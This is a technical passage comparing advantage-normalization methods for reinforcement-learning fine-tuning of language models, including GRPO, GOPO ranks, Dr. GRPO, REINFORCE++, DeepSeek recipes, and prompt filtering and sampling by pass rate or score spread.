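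Part of GOPO's faster progress may come from larger advantages. In groups of eight, its average squared advantage is 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO. The larger advantages weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, and GOPO's models did move away from their starting point faster. A GRPO run with its advantages multiplied by 1.31 would have tested this explanation.

The argument for ranks depends on how well reward models measure differences in practice. In theory, the Bradley-Terry loss fixes the unit of reward, because the difference between two scores determines the odds that one response is preferred to the other. But the training data record only which response was chosen, and a reward model can order most pairs correctly while getting those odds wrong.

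The case for ranking is much weaker when scores are verified. The difference between passing two tests and passing nine is counted directly rather than estimated from people's preferences, and ranking discards it. With a proper scoring rule, ranking would cause the same overconfidence as dividing by the group's spread, because the size of a forecast's loss would no longer matter.

Right-or-wrong rewards also produce many ties. Breaking them at random would give equally correct answers different advantages, and groups whose rewards are all equal would contribute only noise. If tied rollouts share their average rank instead, a correct answer in a group of G rollouts with k successes gets an advantage of 2(G − k)/(G − 1), and a wrong one gets −2k/(G − 1). These are the centered advantages multiplied by 2G/(G − 1), so ranking right-or-wrong rewards this way is the same as Dr. GRPO's centering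 with a larger step.

### Which changes can each method detect?

The next table shows whether a method's advantages change when a developer adds a constant to every score on one prompt or multiplies those scores by a constant. It includes a variant from Hou's experiments that centers the scores and then divides them by the group's mean.

| Method | Constant added on one prompt | Scores multiplied on one prompt |
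|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No change | No change |
| GOPO (ranks) | No change | No change |
| Dr. GRPO, leave-one-out | No change | Change |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | No change | Change |
| STAR-GRPO | No change if both judges' scores shift | Change, up to a limit |
| Centering, then dividing by the group mean | Change | No change |
| Critic, or a remembered pass rate | Change until the estimate catches up | Change |
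| Plain REINFORCE++ | Change | Change |

A method that preserves differences between prompts in the level or spread of their scores also preserves the judge's errors in those differences. Plain REINFORCE++ rewards every rollout on a prompt whose judge is too lenient, and centering without division gives more weight to a prompt whose judge uses a wider range of scores.

### What do laboratories use?

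Published recipes differ, even within one company. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* divided by the group's standard deviation. In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracted the group's mean but did not divide by the standard deviation. Tülu 3 used a critic and standardized the advantages across the batch.

DeepSeek-V3.2's developers also found that different kinds of task benefit from different KL penalty strengths. Without the division, the spread of a task's rewards affects how strongly they compete with the penalty, so adjusting the penalty for each task can restore some balance between tasks. The training program also ignores rollouts with negative advantages if the model has changed too much since it sampled them. This rule still depends on comparison within the group, because a good answer can have a negative advantage when the rest of its group did better.

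### Choosing prompts by pass rate

Absolute scores can also guide training before the program calculates any advantages. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full, as *APR* (2026) describes. Bay and Yearick point out that this changes which groups contribute, while Dr. GRPO changes how much each group contributes. DAPO's filter removes only groups whose advantages are all zero, so by itself it makes the step larger without changing the balance between prompts. It also requires more rollouts. If the filter discards 44 percent of groups, the share Bay and Yearick estimated for Big-Math with groups of eight, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many groups.

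Graded scores for a prompt are rarely all equal, so *RLPR* (2025) drops prompts whose scores have a small standard deviation. The cutoff follows the average standard deviation during training. This removes many of the prompts where dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge trivial differences, but it assumes that a score difference of a given size means the same thing on every prompt. If the judge uses a narrow range of scores on one prompt, the filter could drop that prompt even if its answers differ a lot in quality.

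A stored pass rate distinguishes a prompt the model has mastered from one it can't solve, which neither filter does, so a developer can retire the mastered prompt and return to the unsolved one later. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* gives each prompt its own probability of selection, and *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* sets the number of rollouts for each question.

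Sampling some prompts more often changes the training objective as well as training efficiency. With centered scores, sampling a prompt twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its weight. A developer can therefore emphasize hard prompts by sampling them more often. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also emphasizes hard prompts, but it adds weight to prompts the model has nearly mastered too.
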